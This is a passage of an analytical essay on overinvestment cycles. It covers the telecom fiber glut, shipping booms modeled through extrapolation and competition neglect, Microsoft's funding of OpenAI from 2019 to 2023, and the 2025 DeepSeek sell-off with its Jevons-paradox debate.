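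Those percentages overstate the waste. Digging a trench is expensive and extra strands are cheap, so companies lay spare fiber on purpose, as Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* pointed out in the industry's defense. *Data Networks are Lightly Utilized, and will Stay that Way* (Odlyzko, 2003) found that internet backbones normally ran at 10 to 15 percent of capacity, because companies build for the busiest hour and for future growth. The collapse in prices is better evidence of a glut.

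### How much the statistic explains

Global Crossing, which built a worldwide fiber network, publicly forecast that traffic would double each year. The forecast was correct, but the company went bankrupt. Its rivals were building for tenfold annual growth, and their capacity helped set the price at which Global Crossing had to sell. A company could therefore be ruined by a false statistic that its own managers did not use. Investors financed two large companies in the same market even though they could see that one forecast twofold annual growth and the other tenfold.

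Deregulation brought many of the competing companies into the market. Congress passed the Telecommunications Act in 1996 to open the industry to competition, and Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) argue in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* that the boom can be understood only through changes in regulation and technology. Starr thinks a crash was likely regardless of how much traffic grew. A network is expensive to build, but adding one more customer costs almost nothing, so companies that sell the same service cut prices until some of them fail. More than 50 American telegraph companies were competing in 1851, and by 1866 Western Union had a national monopoly.

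The companies that entered local telephone service after 1996 support this view, because their plans depended on winning customers from the old local monopolies and much less on backbone traffic. The market shares they expected added up to 20 times actual demand, an extreme case of competition neglect. Several of them were bankrupt in 2001, before the worst of the long-haul failures. But in *The Failure of Good Intentions*, Sidak (2003) found overbuilding in long-distance service, which had almost no regulation, while entrants built little in the local networks that regulators controlled most closely. Open entry let companies overbuild, but they still needed a reason to do it on such a scale.

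Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, disputes that the carriers physically overbuilt. He counted 19 national networks in 2001, but found that more than half of the entry consisted of companies leasing or swapping space on each other's routes. When he counted only the miles each company owned, the industry was about as concentrated as one with eight equal firms. He concludes that the leases and swaps were excessive but the construction was not. His findings are good evidence that companies did not dig 19 parallel trenches across the country. They are weaker evidence about the fiber glut, because he measured miles of route, and a mile of route can contain a few strands or several hundred.

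People who believed the 100-day figure could not have acted on it without money from banks and stock investors. Banks lent with little regard for the quality of a plan, and stock investors valued new local carriers by how many cities they had entered and how much they had spent, which rewarded building for its own sake.

Fraud came later. Starr writes that around 2000 some executives began to hide weak results by recording operating costs as investment or by swapping capacity. In a swap, two companies would each sell the other the use of $150 million worth of lines, and the industry would appear to have gained $300 million in revenue. WorldCom's accounting irregularities came to more than $7.4 billion, but honestly run companies failed too. Odlyzko estimates that such accounting delayed the financial collapse by about a year after insiders could see that demand was missing.

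### What became of the fiber

New owners bought the networks for a small fraction of what they had cost to build. Global Crossing had raised $15 billion to build its system, and in March 2003 two Asian companies were offering to take control at a price that valued the whole company at $406.5 million, less than 3% of that amount. 360networks, which had gone bankrupt, had spent $850 million on a transatlantic cable that sold for $18 million, according to a University of Minnesota presentation. The equipment already installed on that cable could carry more than twice the average internet traffic between America and Europe.

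Level 3, whose shares had fallen more than 95 percent, received $500 million from a group led by the investor Warren Buffett and began buying weaker competitors. Other companies came out of bankruptcy without their debts and could undercut rivals that were still repaying theirs, which risked causing more failures. The promoters, lawyers and investment bankers who had arranged the deals kept their fees.

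Internet users gained from the low prices. In 2002 Odlyzko calculated that carrying all American backbone traffic would cost about $2 billion a year at that year's rates, and that a household with a fast connection would use about $3 of backbone capacity a month. The scarce part of the network was now the last stretch to the home. About 80 percent of American households could buy a fast connection by then, but only 10 percent had one.

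In 2001 Coffman and Odlyzko expected supply and demand to roughly balance within a few years if traffic kept doubling. Odlyzko's later figures imply a longer wait. If traffic started at a tenth of the network's 1997 capacity and doubled every year, it would have taken a little over 12 years, until about 2010, to fill 500 times that capacity. Traffic grew to between 140,000 and 250,000 terabytes a month by the end of 2003, around 60 times its level six years earlier. The industry stabilized in 2004, but by then many of the companies that had laid the fiber no longer owned it.

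## Ship orders and the forecasting errors behind them

It is hard to separate a general habit of investors from the particular circumstances of railways and fiber. Dry bulk shipping, which carries coal, iron ore and grain, has had repeated booms and busts, and the research firm Clarksons has price and earnings records going back to 1976. Greenwood and Hanson (2015), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, used the records up to 2010 and found that when ships earn a lot, firms pay high prices for used ships and order many new ones, then get poor returns over the next one to three years. They trace this to extrapolation and competition neglect, and they estimated the size of both errors.

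### Why ship earnings swing

The largest shipowner has about 3 percent of the world's fleet, and many owners have a single ship. A new ship takes one to four years to arrive, and the wait grows when shipyards are busy. It then stays in service for 20 to 30 years, according to the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021). Customers hardly change their shipments when freight rates move, because sea freight is a small part of their costs and they have few alternatives. Since neither the fleet nor the cargo adjusts quickly, a modest change in demand changes freight rates a lot.

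*Sinking Ships* (Doshchyn, 2023) gives the price range of a five-year-old Panamax, a mid-sized bulk carrier, from 1976 to 2020 in 2011 dollars. Its series for net orders, which are new orders minus cancellations and scrapping, starts in 1996.

| | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly earnings after crew costs and depreciation | −$1.0 million | $3.7 million | $26.9 million |
| Price of the ship | $12.4 million | $33.9 million | $103.2 million |
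| Industry's net orders over a year, as a share of the fleet | −4% | 7% | 42% |

When ships' earnings rise above normal, an average of 44 percent of the excess remains after one year and 17 percent after two, as new ships arrive and demand settles.

By a rough calculation, peak prices were far higher than that pattern justified. The highest earnings were about $23 million above average. If 44 percent of the excess persists each year, the extra earnings total about $41 million (23 + 10 + 4.5 and so on). But the highest price was $69 million above average. To justify it, two thirds of the excess would have had to persist each year, and more once buyers allowed for interest. This gives only a rough idea of the size of the error, because the two peaks may not fall in the same month and new ships may also have cost more at the time. In an example in the trade publication Maritime Professional,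 investors who bought a five-year-old Panamax between 1998 and 2006 earned 20 to 44 percent a year, while a buyer in 2008 lost $82.1 million on the ship's value.

### The model

Greenwood and Hanson (2013), in their *Internet Appendix*, derive the results from three relationships.

- Earnings per ship = A − B × Q − C. A is the strength of demand and Q is the number of ships. B is the amount by which one more ship lowers the earnings of every ship, and C is the cost of running a ship, including depreciation.
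- The price of a ship, P, is the sum of the earnings that buyers expect in all later years, discounted at the return they require, r.
- Orders, I, equal (P − R) / k. R is the cost of a new ship, so firms order when a ship is worth more than it costs to build. If expanding quickly is expensive, k is large and they order less.

Firms make errors in forecasting both demand, A, and the size of the fleet, Q. When demand is above its normal level by an amount D, the excess next year will average ρ₀ × D, but firms extrapolate and expect ρ₁ × D, where ρ₁ is larger than ρ₀. Firms also underestimate how much the fleet will grow, an error called competition neglect. The fleet will grow from Q to Q + I, but they expect it to grow only to Q + θ × I, where θ is between 0 and 1. If θ is 1, firms foresee everything their rivals order, and if θ is 0, each firm plans as if nobody else will order anything.

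The two errors lower the return that owners actually earn:

Average return = r − [(1 − θ) × b × I + (ρ₁ − ρ₀) × a × D] / P

Here a and b are positive numbers that depend on the rest of the model. Neglecting rivals lowers owners' returns most when the whole industry is ordering heavily, and extrapolation lowers them most when demand is far above normal. If firms make neither error, both terms are zero and owners earn r on average, in both booms and slumps.

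### Ten firms with the same plan

Suppose ten shipping firms own 1,000 ships between them, and demand rises permanently by enough to employ 100 more. Each firm orders 100 ships to meet the new demand, ignoring the other nine. The yards deliver 1,000 new ships, 900 more than the new demand can employ.

Real firms know that their rivals are also ordering. Suppose each of the ten firms foresees half of its rivals' orders. Each then orders x ships so that its own order plus half of the other nine firms' orders equals 100, or x + 0.5 × 9x = 100. That gives about 18 ships per firm and 182 in total, still nearly twice what the market needs. If firms foresaw all of their rivals' orders, they would order 10 each.

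Now suppose that half of the rise in demand fades before the ships arrive, so the market needs only 50 more. Some firms forecast this correctly, while others expect it to need 75 more. The table shows how many ships the industry orders in each case.

| | Firms foresee all of rivals' orders | Firms foresee half of them |
|---|---|---|
| Firms expect work for 50 more ships (correct) | 50 | 91 |
| Firms expect work for 75 more ships | 75 | 136 |

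Extrapolation alone raises orders by half, and competition neglect alone raises them by about four fifths. Together they raise orders to 2.7 times what the market needs, because each firm overestimates the gap and too many firms try to fill it. Greenwood and Hanson show that the errors also amplify each other in the full model, and they conclude from their estimates that modest errors can produce dramatic swings in prices and investment.

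Severe competition neglect can also turn a shortage directly into a glut. Suppose the fleet is 100 ships short and the industry orders 120, but each firm expects only half that number. Every firm expects a shortage of 40 ships next year, and instead there are 20 too many. Firms then scrap too many ships because they underestimate how many others will scrap. The fleet keeps alternating between too large and too small, although every owner expects it to settle.

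### Telling the two errors apart

Greenwood and Hanson had no survey of shipowners' expectations, so they inferred them by searching for the values of θ, ρ₁ and the other unknowns that made a simulated industry behave most like the real one. They compared the two on statistics such as average earnings, the variability of prices and how well current conditions predicted later returns.

The two errors would produce different patterns in the data. If firms only neglect their rivals, low returns follow heavy ordering, and earnings don't help predict returns once the industry's orders are known. If firms only extrapolate, low returns follow strong demand, so high earnings predict low returns. But for a given level of earnings, heavier ordering then predicts higher returns, because it suggests that ships are earning well due to a shortage of ships, which firms judge correctly, rather than a burst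 of demand, which they expect to last too long. In the 2013 working-paper version of *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, Greenwood and Hanson reported that they needed both errors to explain their findings.

Evidence from container ships, a separate market, is less clear. *An analysis of irrational behaviour in container shipping*, a master's thesis, finds that investors valued these ships as if high earnings would last much longer than they do, which is evidence of extrapolation. The thesis rejects competition neglect because ordering did not predict returns to a statistically significant degree. But this is weak evidence against competition neglect, because in a test that also accounts for earnings, the two errors push the effect of ordering in opposite directions. The result could therefore be near zero if firms made both errors.

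Outside shipping, some researchers have recorded firms' forecasts directly. Fisman's *The Effect of Foreign Competition on Forecasting Bias* used surveys of firms in five African countries and found that firms without foreign competitors relied more on recent sales trends and were more overoptimistic than firms with foreign competitors. These errors affected how much inventory the firms held. *A Behavioral Foundation for the Investment Wedge* (L'Huillier, Lopez and Singh, 2025) adds competition neglect to a model of a whole economy. In slides from July 2026, L'Huillier and colleagues report that the model generates booms and busts in investment and fits surveys of firms' earnings forecasts. This fit supports competition neglect only indirectly, since other errors might produce similar forecasts.

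### A retest that weakened the result

Doshchyn, an economist at Oxford, exactly reproduced the original results for earnings and prices, then changed one thing at a time. A more cautious statistical test made the results less certain. The "standard" Panamax ship in the price records had grown from 60,000 tonnes before 1993 to 76,000 after 2010, and correcting for this shrank the link between earnings and later returns by about 40 percent, so that it was no longer statistically significant. Adding ten more years of data shrank it by a further 30 percent. The link between ship prices and later returns also weakened, but it held up better.

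Doshchyn then separated global recessions from other times. In recessions, when ship prices were lower by one standard deviation, a typical-sized move, buyers earned about 12 percentage points more over the next year and 25 more over two years. Outside recessions, there was no detectable link between prices and later returns. This is evidence against overreaction to booms, which would have made returns predictably poor for buyers in good times.

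Doshchyn's explanation is a shortage of cash. In a slump, indebted owners have to sell ships, but the natural buyers, other shipping firms, are also short of money, and banks are reluctant to lend. Ships therefore sell for less than they are worth, and anyone who can afford one does well. Court-ordered auctions of ships rise sharply in recessions, as this account predicts.

Doshchyn's definition of a recession covers about 45 percent of the months, including some with very high ship prices. But the result also holds with stricter definitions, and for prices and earnings it gets stronger in recession months when ships were cheap. The data series on ordering is about half as long, and the estimates are too imprecise to show whether heavy ordering in good times leads to poor returns.

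Both sides agree that high shipping earnings fade within two or three years, but they disagree about whether buyers anticipate this. Buying at the 2008 peak looks like a mistake by almost any measure, though that is one episode, and the evidence that shipowners regularly make the same mistake in booms is weaker now than it was in 2015.

Some ordering in that boom also had a cause unrelated to forecasting. The economist Myrto Kalouptsidi found strong evidence that the Chinese government had reduced its shipyards' costs by 15 to 20 percent between 2006 and 2012. Owners had good reason to order cheap ships, and cheap new ships lower the value of old ones even if everyone forecasts demand correctly.

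### From ships to data centers

The ten-firm example ended with 1,136 ships and work for 1,050, a surplus of 8 percent. If a 1 percent cut in freight rates brings in only 0.2 percent more cargo, rates must fall by about a third before every ship has work. If a 1 percent cut brings in 2 percent more, a fall of 4 percent is enough. Shipping is like the first case, but computing may be closer to the second, because people find new uses for it as it gets cheaper.

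In Greenwood and Hanson's model, when customers respond strongly to price, competition neglect does less damage to returns because rivals' extra capacity hardly lowers the price. Extrapolation does more damage, because firms that do not expect new capacity to push prices down respond more aggressively to a rise in demand and lose more if it fades. High costs of expanding quickly have a similar effect, and data center builders face these costs too, as they wait for chips and grid connections. If the model applies to AI, the bigger danger is overestimating how long strong demand will last.

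The history of fiber-optic networks is a reason to be cautious about assuming that cheaper capacity will attract users. Bandwidth prices collapsed after 2000, but internet traffic grew no faster from 2000 to 2003 than in the previous three years.

Data center builders are also far fewer than shipowners, and they publish their spending plans, so they almost certainly know what their rivals are planning. They may copy each other instead. Bustamante and Frésard (2017), in *Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers' Investment?*, estimated that firms raise investment by 10 percent when investment by firms selling similar products rises by one standard deviation. The effect is stronger in concentrated industries. They suggest that firms treat their rivals' spending as information about the market. That is sensible if the rivals know something the firm doesn't, but if they are all relying on the same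 forecast, each budget makes the others look better supported than they are. Fear of losing a race gives data center builders another reason to build.

The model also assumes that demand fluctuates around a fixed normal level and that a new ship always costs the same. Greenwood and Hanson note that they could add a steady trend in demand, but for AI nobody knows the trend. A shipowner has to guess how long a boom will last, while a data center planner has to guess a growth rate, and any error in that rate compounds over the lead time. A ship can still carry the same cargo after a bad decade, but servers last only a few years, and a buyer who waits may get better chips for the same money. Memory chip makers, which also go through booms and busts, have the same problem.

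Doshchyn's account depends much less on how customers respond to price. It requires expensive, specialized equipment, owners with debts, and buyers who run short of cash at the same time as the sellers. Doshchyn expects similar effects in airlines, shale oil and specialized real estate. Data center owners who had to sell in a slump would sell largely to other cloud companies, which would be losing customers too.

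## Microsoft's decision to fund OpenAI, 2019 to 2023

Microsoft's leaders discussed their beliefs about AI in emails to each other, some of which two lawsuits have made public. This is more direct evidence than Greenwood and Hanson had for shipowners, whose beliefs they had to infer from the prices the shipowners paid. In January 2018 several of Microsoft's leaders doubted that OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab, was worth subsidizing. Eighteen months later Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, and by January 2023 it had committed $13 billion.

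### A model Microsoft could not copy quickly

On June 12, 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its co-founder Bill Gates about OpenAI and two Google labs, DeepMind and Google Brain. Scott said he had been "highly dismissive" of the labs when they were competing to build systems that played games, and he called this "a mistake."

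Scott changed course after the labs turned their computing systems to language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text. Microsoft's engineers tried to train their own copy of BERT-large, a version of Google's language model BERT with about 340 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Although they had Google's design to follow, they needed about six months because Microsoft's computing infrastructure was inadequate. Google already had a head start of at least six months, so by Scott's count it had a year to put BERT into products and move on to larger models.

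One of Microsoft's measures of how well Google's search engine answered questions had just risen by 10 percentage points, which Scott attributed to models like BERT. He also thought Gmail's feature for finishing people's sentences was getting "scarily good." He judged Microsoft to be several years behind its competitors in the scale of its machine learning.

Nadella forwarded the email the same day to Amy Hood, the finance chief, saying it explained "why I want us to do this" and why Microsoft would make sure its infrastructure teams delivered. The exchange, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google, according to *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024). Most of the four-page exchange is redacted.

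### The doubts of 2017 and 2018

Earlier emails come from Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accuses OpenAI, the lab he co-founded, of abandoning its nonprofit mission and names Microsoft as a co-defendant. In 2016 Microsoft won OpenAI as a customer from Amazon by offering it $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026). OpenAI used it up quickly, and in August 2017 Sam Altman, one of the lab's leaders, asked for more computing, worth about $300 million at list prices. OpenAI wanted to train a system to beat the best human players at the video game Dota 2, but could pay for only part of the computing.

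Jason Zander, an executive at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, told Nadella that the cost made the deal a "non-starter." The technology news site GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the case, describes the argument that followed. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no sign of an imminent breakthrough in artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can learn any task. Scott complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (the graphics processors that do most AI computing). Nadella could not tell what research the lab was doing or how it would help Microsoft, though it was clearly pushing AI harder than Microsoft's own teams or its other customers. Microsoft turned down the request, and OpenAI took the Dota project to Google.

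The same executives worried about losing OpenAI. Zander's worst case was that it would leave for Amazon, criticize Azure and then produce a big innovation that Amazon would share. Scott wanted OpenAI's goodwill but was not sure it was worth the price. Executives could worry about losing OpenAI without believing in its research, as long as they thought a breakthrough was possible and a rival might get it.

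### The first billion

Less than two years after refusing OpenAI $300 million of computing, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in the company, partly because OpenAI was now doing different research. Nadella later testified that he and Scott made the decision after concluding that OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than other approaches. These models used the transformer design, as BERT did. Gates, who had also received Scott's email, wanted Microsoft to develop its own AI instead.

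The terms were also much better for Microsoft than in 2017, when OpenAI had mainly offered publicity and a joint team. In July 2019 Microsoft got the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, a license to sell its technology and an option to invest a second billion. Microsoft had also contributed 85 percent of the partners' money in OpenAI's new for-profit arm, which let it block major decisions.

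OpenAI had capped its investors' profits, but Hood remarked that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies. If OpenAI succeeded, Hood expected Microsoft to earn far more from Azure than from its share of the profits. The financing was circular because OpenAI would spend much of Microsoft's money on Microsoft's own cloud. Microsoft's belief in OpenAI therefore led it to spend largely on computers. In May 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI's exclusive use.

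Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in March 2021 and did not disclose it until January 2023.

### A biology examination

*The Age of AI has Begun* describes Gates's regular meetings with the OpenAI team from 2016 and how their steady progress impressed him. In mid-2022 he challenged them to build a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American high school students take for college credit, without training it specifically for the questions. He chose biology because the exam tests critical thinking as well as facts, and he expected the work to take two or three years.

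In September 2022, Gates watched OpenAI test an early version of the model later released as GPT-4 on an Advanced Placement biology exam. It answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly, then six open-ended questions, and an outside expert gave the whole exam a 5, the top score. Someone also asked the model what to say to a father with a sick child, and Gates thought its answer was probably better than most people in the room would have given. He called the model the most important advance in technology since the graphical user interface, which he had first seen in 1980.

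Microsoft and OpenAI had already begun negotiating a much larger investment that summer. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in notes from the time that people at the company most often cited a goal of $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott needed to see that figure to justify investing as much as $10 billion.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months. By the end of January, 6 million people were using it each day, which was all that OpenAI's computing capacity could handle, and OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Microsoft had just made its $10 billion investment. OpenAI started charging $20 a month on February 1.

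| Date | Microsoft's commitment | Latest evidence its leaders had |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | Six months to copy BERT-large; better answers from Google search |
| March 2021 | Up to $2 billion | GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that Microsoft licensed in September 2020 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | The biology exam; ChatGPT's first two months |

### How good the evidence was

Microsoft's six-month struggle to train BERT-large was unusually reliable evidence of its gap with Google, because both companies had trained the same model and nobody had arranged it to impress Scott. But the comparison did not include OpenAI. A company that discovers such a gap can buy a share in a stronger lab or, as Gates wanted, spend the money on its own engineers and machines. The struggle also did not show Scott whether larger models would keep improving or whether anyone would pay for them.

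The improvement in Google's search results came closer to answering that last question, because it showed that whatever Google had changed was useful in a product people used every day. Scott could not see inside Google's systems, though, so he was inferring, as an expert, that BERT-like models were responsible. He also chose one of the several measures that Microsoft watched, and a search engine that answers more questions does not necessarily earn more from advertising.

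Gates's test was stronger than most demonstrations because he chose the task and an outsider marked the answers. Its weakness is that OpenAI knew the exam in advance. Developers collect much of their training text online, where practice questions for a popular school exam are easy to find, and Gates does not explain how anyone ruled out that the model had seen similar ones. Memorization is a less convincing explanation for the six written answers. The speed that surprised Gates is also less impressive than it looks, because training a large model takes months and OpenAI was probably already working on this one when he set the challenge.

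A high exam score is also weak evidence of a model's reliability or cost. Gates wrote that models still recommended nonexistent hotels and got mathematics problems wrong, though he expected developers to fix most of this within two years. He also thought that a personal AI assistant was not yet feasible because training and running the models cost too much.

None of this was evidence of how much customers would pay. The $100 million revenue target was only a modest test of demand, since it was 1 percent of the investment under discussion. ChatGPT was much better evidence of demand, though its first 100 million users were not yet paying.

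### What the emails can prove

Scott and Nadella wrote to each other weeks before the 2019 deal and had no reason to expect outside readers, so their exchange is good evidence of what they were thinking. It is weaker evidence that the BERT episode caused the investment. Nadella's phrase "why I want us to do this" suggests he had already decided, and the email may have mattered mainly for explaining the decision to Hood. The redacted passages could contain other reasons for the investment.

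The remaining documents have their own bias. Musk's lawyers chose exhibits that supported their case, and Nadella testified years later as the head of a company that Musk was suing. Scott's email is mostly about falling behind Google, Nadella's testimony is about the promise of OpenAI's research, and Zander's email is about Amazon. All of these motives could have been real, and the documents do not show whether Microsoft would have invested if one had been absent.

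Gates's test probably did not cause the $10 billion investment, because the negotiations began before it. By then Gates was working full-time on philanthropy, and the essay does not mention the deal. At most, the test turned him from an influential sceptic of the 2019 deal into an enthusiast. ChatGPT was also released too late to start the negotiations, though it may have made Microsoft more willing to complete them.

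### How the bet turned out

When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, Nadella publicly offered to hire the lab's staff, which Microsoft estimated would cost about $25 billion, nearly twice the total it had committed to OpenAI. The board reinstated Altman within days. OpenAI's revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, so Nadella and Scott were right about the lab as well as the promise of language models.

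Microsoft has put in $11.9 billion of the $13 billion, according to the Polish news site CentrumXP's summary of Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026. It owns 27 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth $135 billion at the $500 billion valuation of October 2025. Microsoft told investors that month that it had made roughly ten times its money. That gain is on paper and depends on the valuation used. During the negotiations over the stake, Morgan Stanley, which was working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion. That would make 27 percent worth $33 billion to $48 billion, or about three to four times what Microsoft had paid in. Microsoft had reason to argue for a low valuation, since it would have justified a larger share.

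Hood's expectation about Azure has proved largely right. Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including a share of OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI still owed it $6 billion at year-end. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports another $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue. Very little of this can be Microsoft's own money coming back, because its funding of OpenAI rose by only about $0.3 billion between September 2025, when it stood at $11.6 billion (Windows Central, *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*), and June 2026.

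As the title of that article indicates, Microsoft's accounts implied that OpenAI had lost about $11.5 billion in three months, so it relied on outside funding to pay its bills. Microsoft also does not tell its shareholders how much profit it makes on OpenAI's business (Prior, 2026).

Microsoft now depends heavily on OpenAI as a customer. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, cites an analysis of Microsoft's filings that traces about 70 percent of its AI revenue to OpenAI. In October 2025, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results show that customers had contracted for $677 billion of future business by the end of September 2026. If OpenAI has spent little of its commitment so far, it accounts for about a third of that total.

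Microsoft has lost the exclusive rights it bought in 2019. Earlier in 2025 it had slowed some of its own data center building, and under the October 2025 agreement it gave up the right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing capacity. Six days later OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Under terms that Microsoft (2026) announced in April, OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company. Microsoft keeps a nonexclusive license to OpenAI's technology until 2032 and receives a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total.

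In 2018, Zander feared that OpenAI would take a big innovation to Amazon. The advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) notes that Amazon announced plans in February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, nearly four times Microsoft's total commitment.

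## Two market scares in 2025: DeepSeek and the "95 percent" report

Most shareholders can't set OpenAI a private exam, as Bill Gates could, so they have to judge AI from published papers and news stories. In 2025 these twice made them suddenly pessimistic. On January 27 Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value because DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, appeared to have built an excellent model very cheaply. In August technology shares slid after headlines that 95 percent of companies' AI pilots had earned nothing. The biggest buyers of chips spent more after each scare.

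### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek is an affiliate of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. In December 2024 it published a language model called V3 along with the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Its engineers had trained the model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a weaker version of the H100, for just under two months, or 2.788 million chip-hours. They calculated a training cost of $5.576 million by assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour.

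The figure covers only the final training run. DeepSeek said it excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs, algorithms and data. Because the figure is a hypothetical rental cost, it also excludes salaries and the price of buying the cluster.

Even taken as the cost of one training run, DeepSeek's figure invited a misleading comparison. Stanford's AI Index put the computing cost of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a model of similar quality, at about $170 million, or 30 times as much. But Llama's training took only 11 times as many chip-hours, 30.84 million according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). The rest of the gap comes from the price of a chip-hour, which works out at about $5.50 in the Stanford estimate and $2 in DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's saving in computing was large, especially given its weaker chips, but the dollar figures made it look almost three times larger.

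The chip-hours themselves are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas that relate a model's size and training data to the computing it needs. For a model like V3, they predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. V3 was efficient, but its computing needs followed the same formulas as other models'.

### Why chip shares fell

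The cost figure had been public for a month before investors reacted to it. On January 20 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that writes out many intermediate reasoning steps before it answers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific tests. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. R1 was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it.

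A week later, by January 27, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent that day. The company's one-day loss of $589 billion in market value was the largest in US stock market history and more than double the previous record of $279 billion, according to The Edge Singapore.

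The investors' reasoning went roughly as follows. Forecasts of chip sales assumed that each leading model would cost a fortune to train and a lot to run. If a lab could do both for a small fraction of the money, then the forecasts were too high, and so were the budgets based on them. Share prices between the close on January 24 and the close on January 27 fit this account:

| Company or index | Change |
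|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% |
| Amazon | +0.2% |
| Meta | +1.9% |

Chip sellers' shares fell sharply, while shares in two of the biggest chip buyers rose slightly. Investors who thought AI had become less valuable would have sold the buyers' shares too.

A later episode supports the same reading. In July 2026 another Chinese lab, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which was also close to the best models but cost nearly as much to use. The Nasdaq 100 fell about 3 percent, as it had in January 2025, but Nvidia lost only 4.6 percent. Shares in rival Chinese labs fell the most, with Zhipu AI down 35 percent. Taboga warns that other news moved prices in both periods, including a wider sell-off of chip shares in 2026, so the contrast is only suggestive.

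The argument for selling Nvidia was based on the assumption that people would use a more or less fixed amount of AI. DeepSeek itself did not seem to need fewer chips. Its chief executive had complained in 2024 that the company's problem was the American ban on shipments of advanced chips, and that money had never been one.

### The Jevons argument

Satya Nadella responded on LinkedIn the day of the crash, writing "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicting that use of AI would skyrocket as it got cheaper (Fortune, 2025). The economist William Stanley Jevons had noticed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines got more power from each ton, because cheaper power attracted new uses.

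People nearly always use more of something when its price falls, but demand for chips rises only if use grows by a larger factor than the one by which computing per task falls. Price elasticity is roughly the percentage rise in use that follows a 1 percent fall in price. If the computing needed for a task and its price both fall to a tenth, and the elasticity is E, use grows by a factor of 10^E and total computing changes by a factor of 10^(E − 1).

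| Elasticity | Tasks done | Total computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 3.2 | × 0.32 |
| 1.0 | × 10 | × 1 |
| 1.1 | × 12.6 | × 1.26 |
| 1.5 | × 32 | × 3.2 |

So Nadella's reply holds only if the elasticity is above 1, and it justifies much bigger budgets only if the elasticity is well above 1. The exception is when a price falls because sellers accept thinner margins. Each task then needs as much computing as before, so any rise in use means more work for chips. Some of R1's low price probably came from thinner margins, because any cloud company could run the model and compete to sell it.

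The direct estimates give Nadella's view little support. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) put the short-run elasticity just above 1 and see limited scope for the paradox. *State of AI* (2026) examines 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. It finds that demand is inelastic overall, though some cheap, fast models did attract many new uses. At those elasticities, cheaper AI would leave the need for chips roughly unchanged or reduce it.

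Later events were much closer to Nadella's prediction. Taboga estimates that weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 7.5 trillion a year later and 58 trillion in July 2026. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same months a year later. Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice.

That may overstate the effect of low prices. OpenRouter is a single marketplace, and some of its growth must come from customers who used to buy elsewhere. UUNET's traffic figures misled fiber investors in the same way. Models also improved a lot over those eighteen months. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that the average request from a coding agent, a program that writes and tests software largely by itself, grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October. Prices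 were falling at the time, but the paper's estimates of how price affects request size are slightly negative or slightly positive depending on the method, while more capable models clearly attract larger requests.

Even if the short-run estimates are right, they don't settle the matter, because a company may need a year or more to build a product around a cheaper model. On the whole, the investors who sold in January 2025 were wrong about demand for chips, which probably grew more because of better models than because of lower prices.

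Higher use of AI does not guarantee higher profits for the companies that sell it. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025) pointed out that technology shares also depended on near-monopoly profits, and that DeepSeek made the market look more competitive. This worry has held up better. The four leading American labs' closed models, whose weights are private, fell from 64 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025 to 23 percent in July 2026, although their traffic grew almost fortyfold.

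### What the buyers announced

All four of the largest buyers reported results within two weeks of the crash.

| Company | Date (2025) | Spending in 2024 | Plan |
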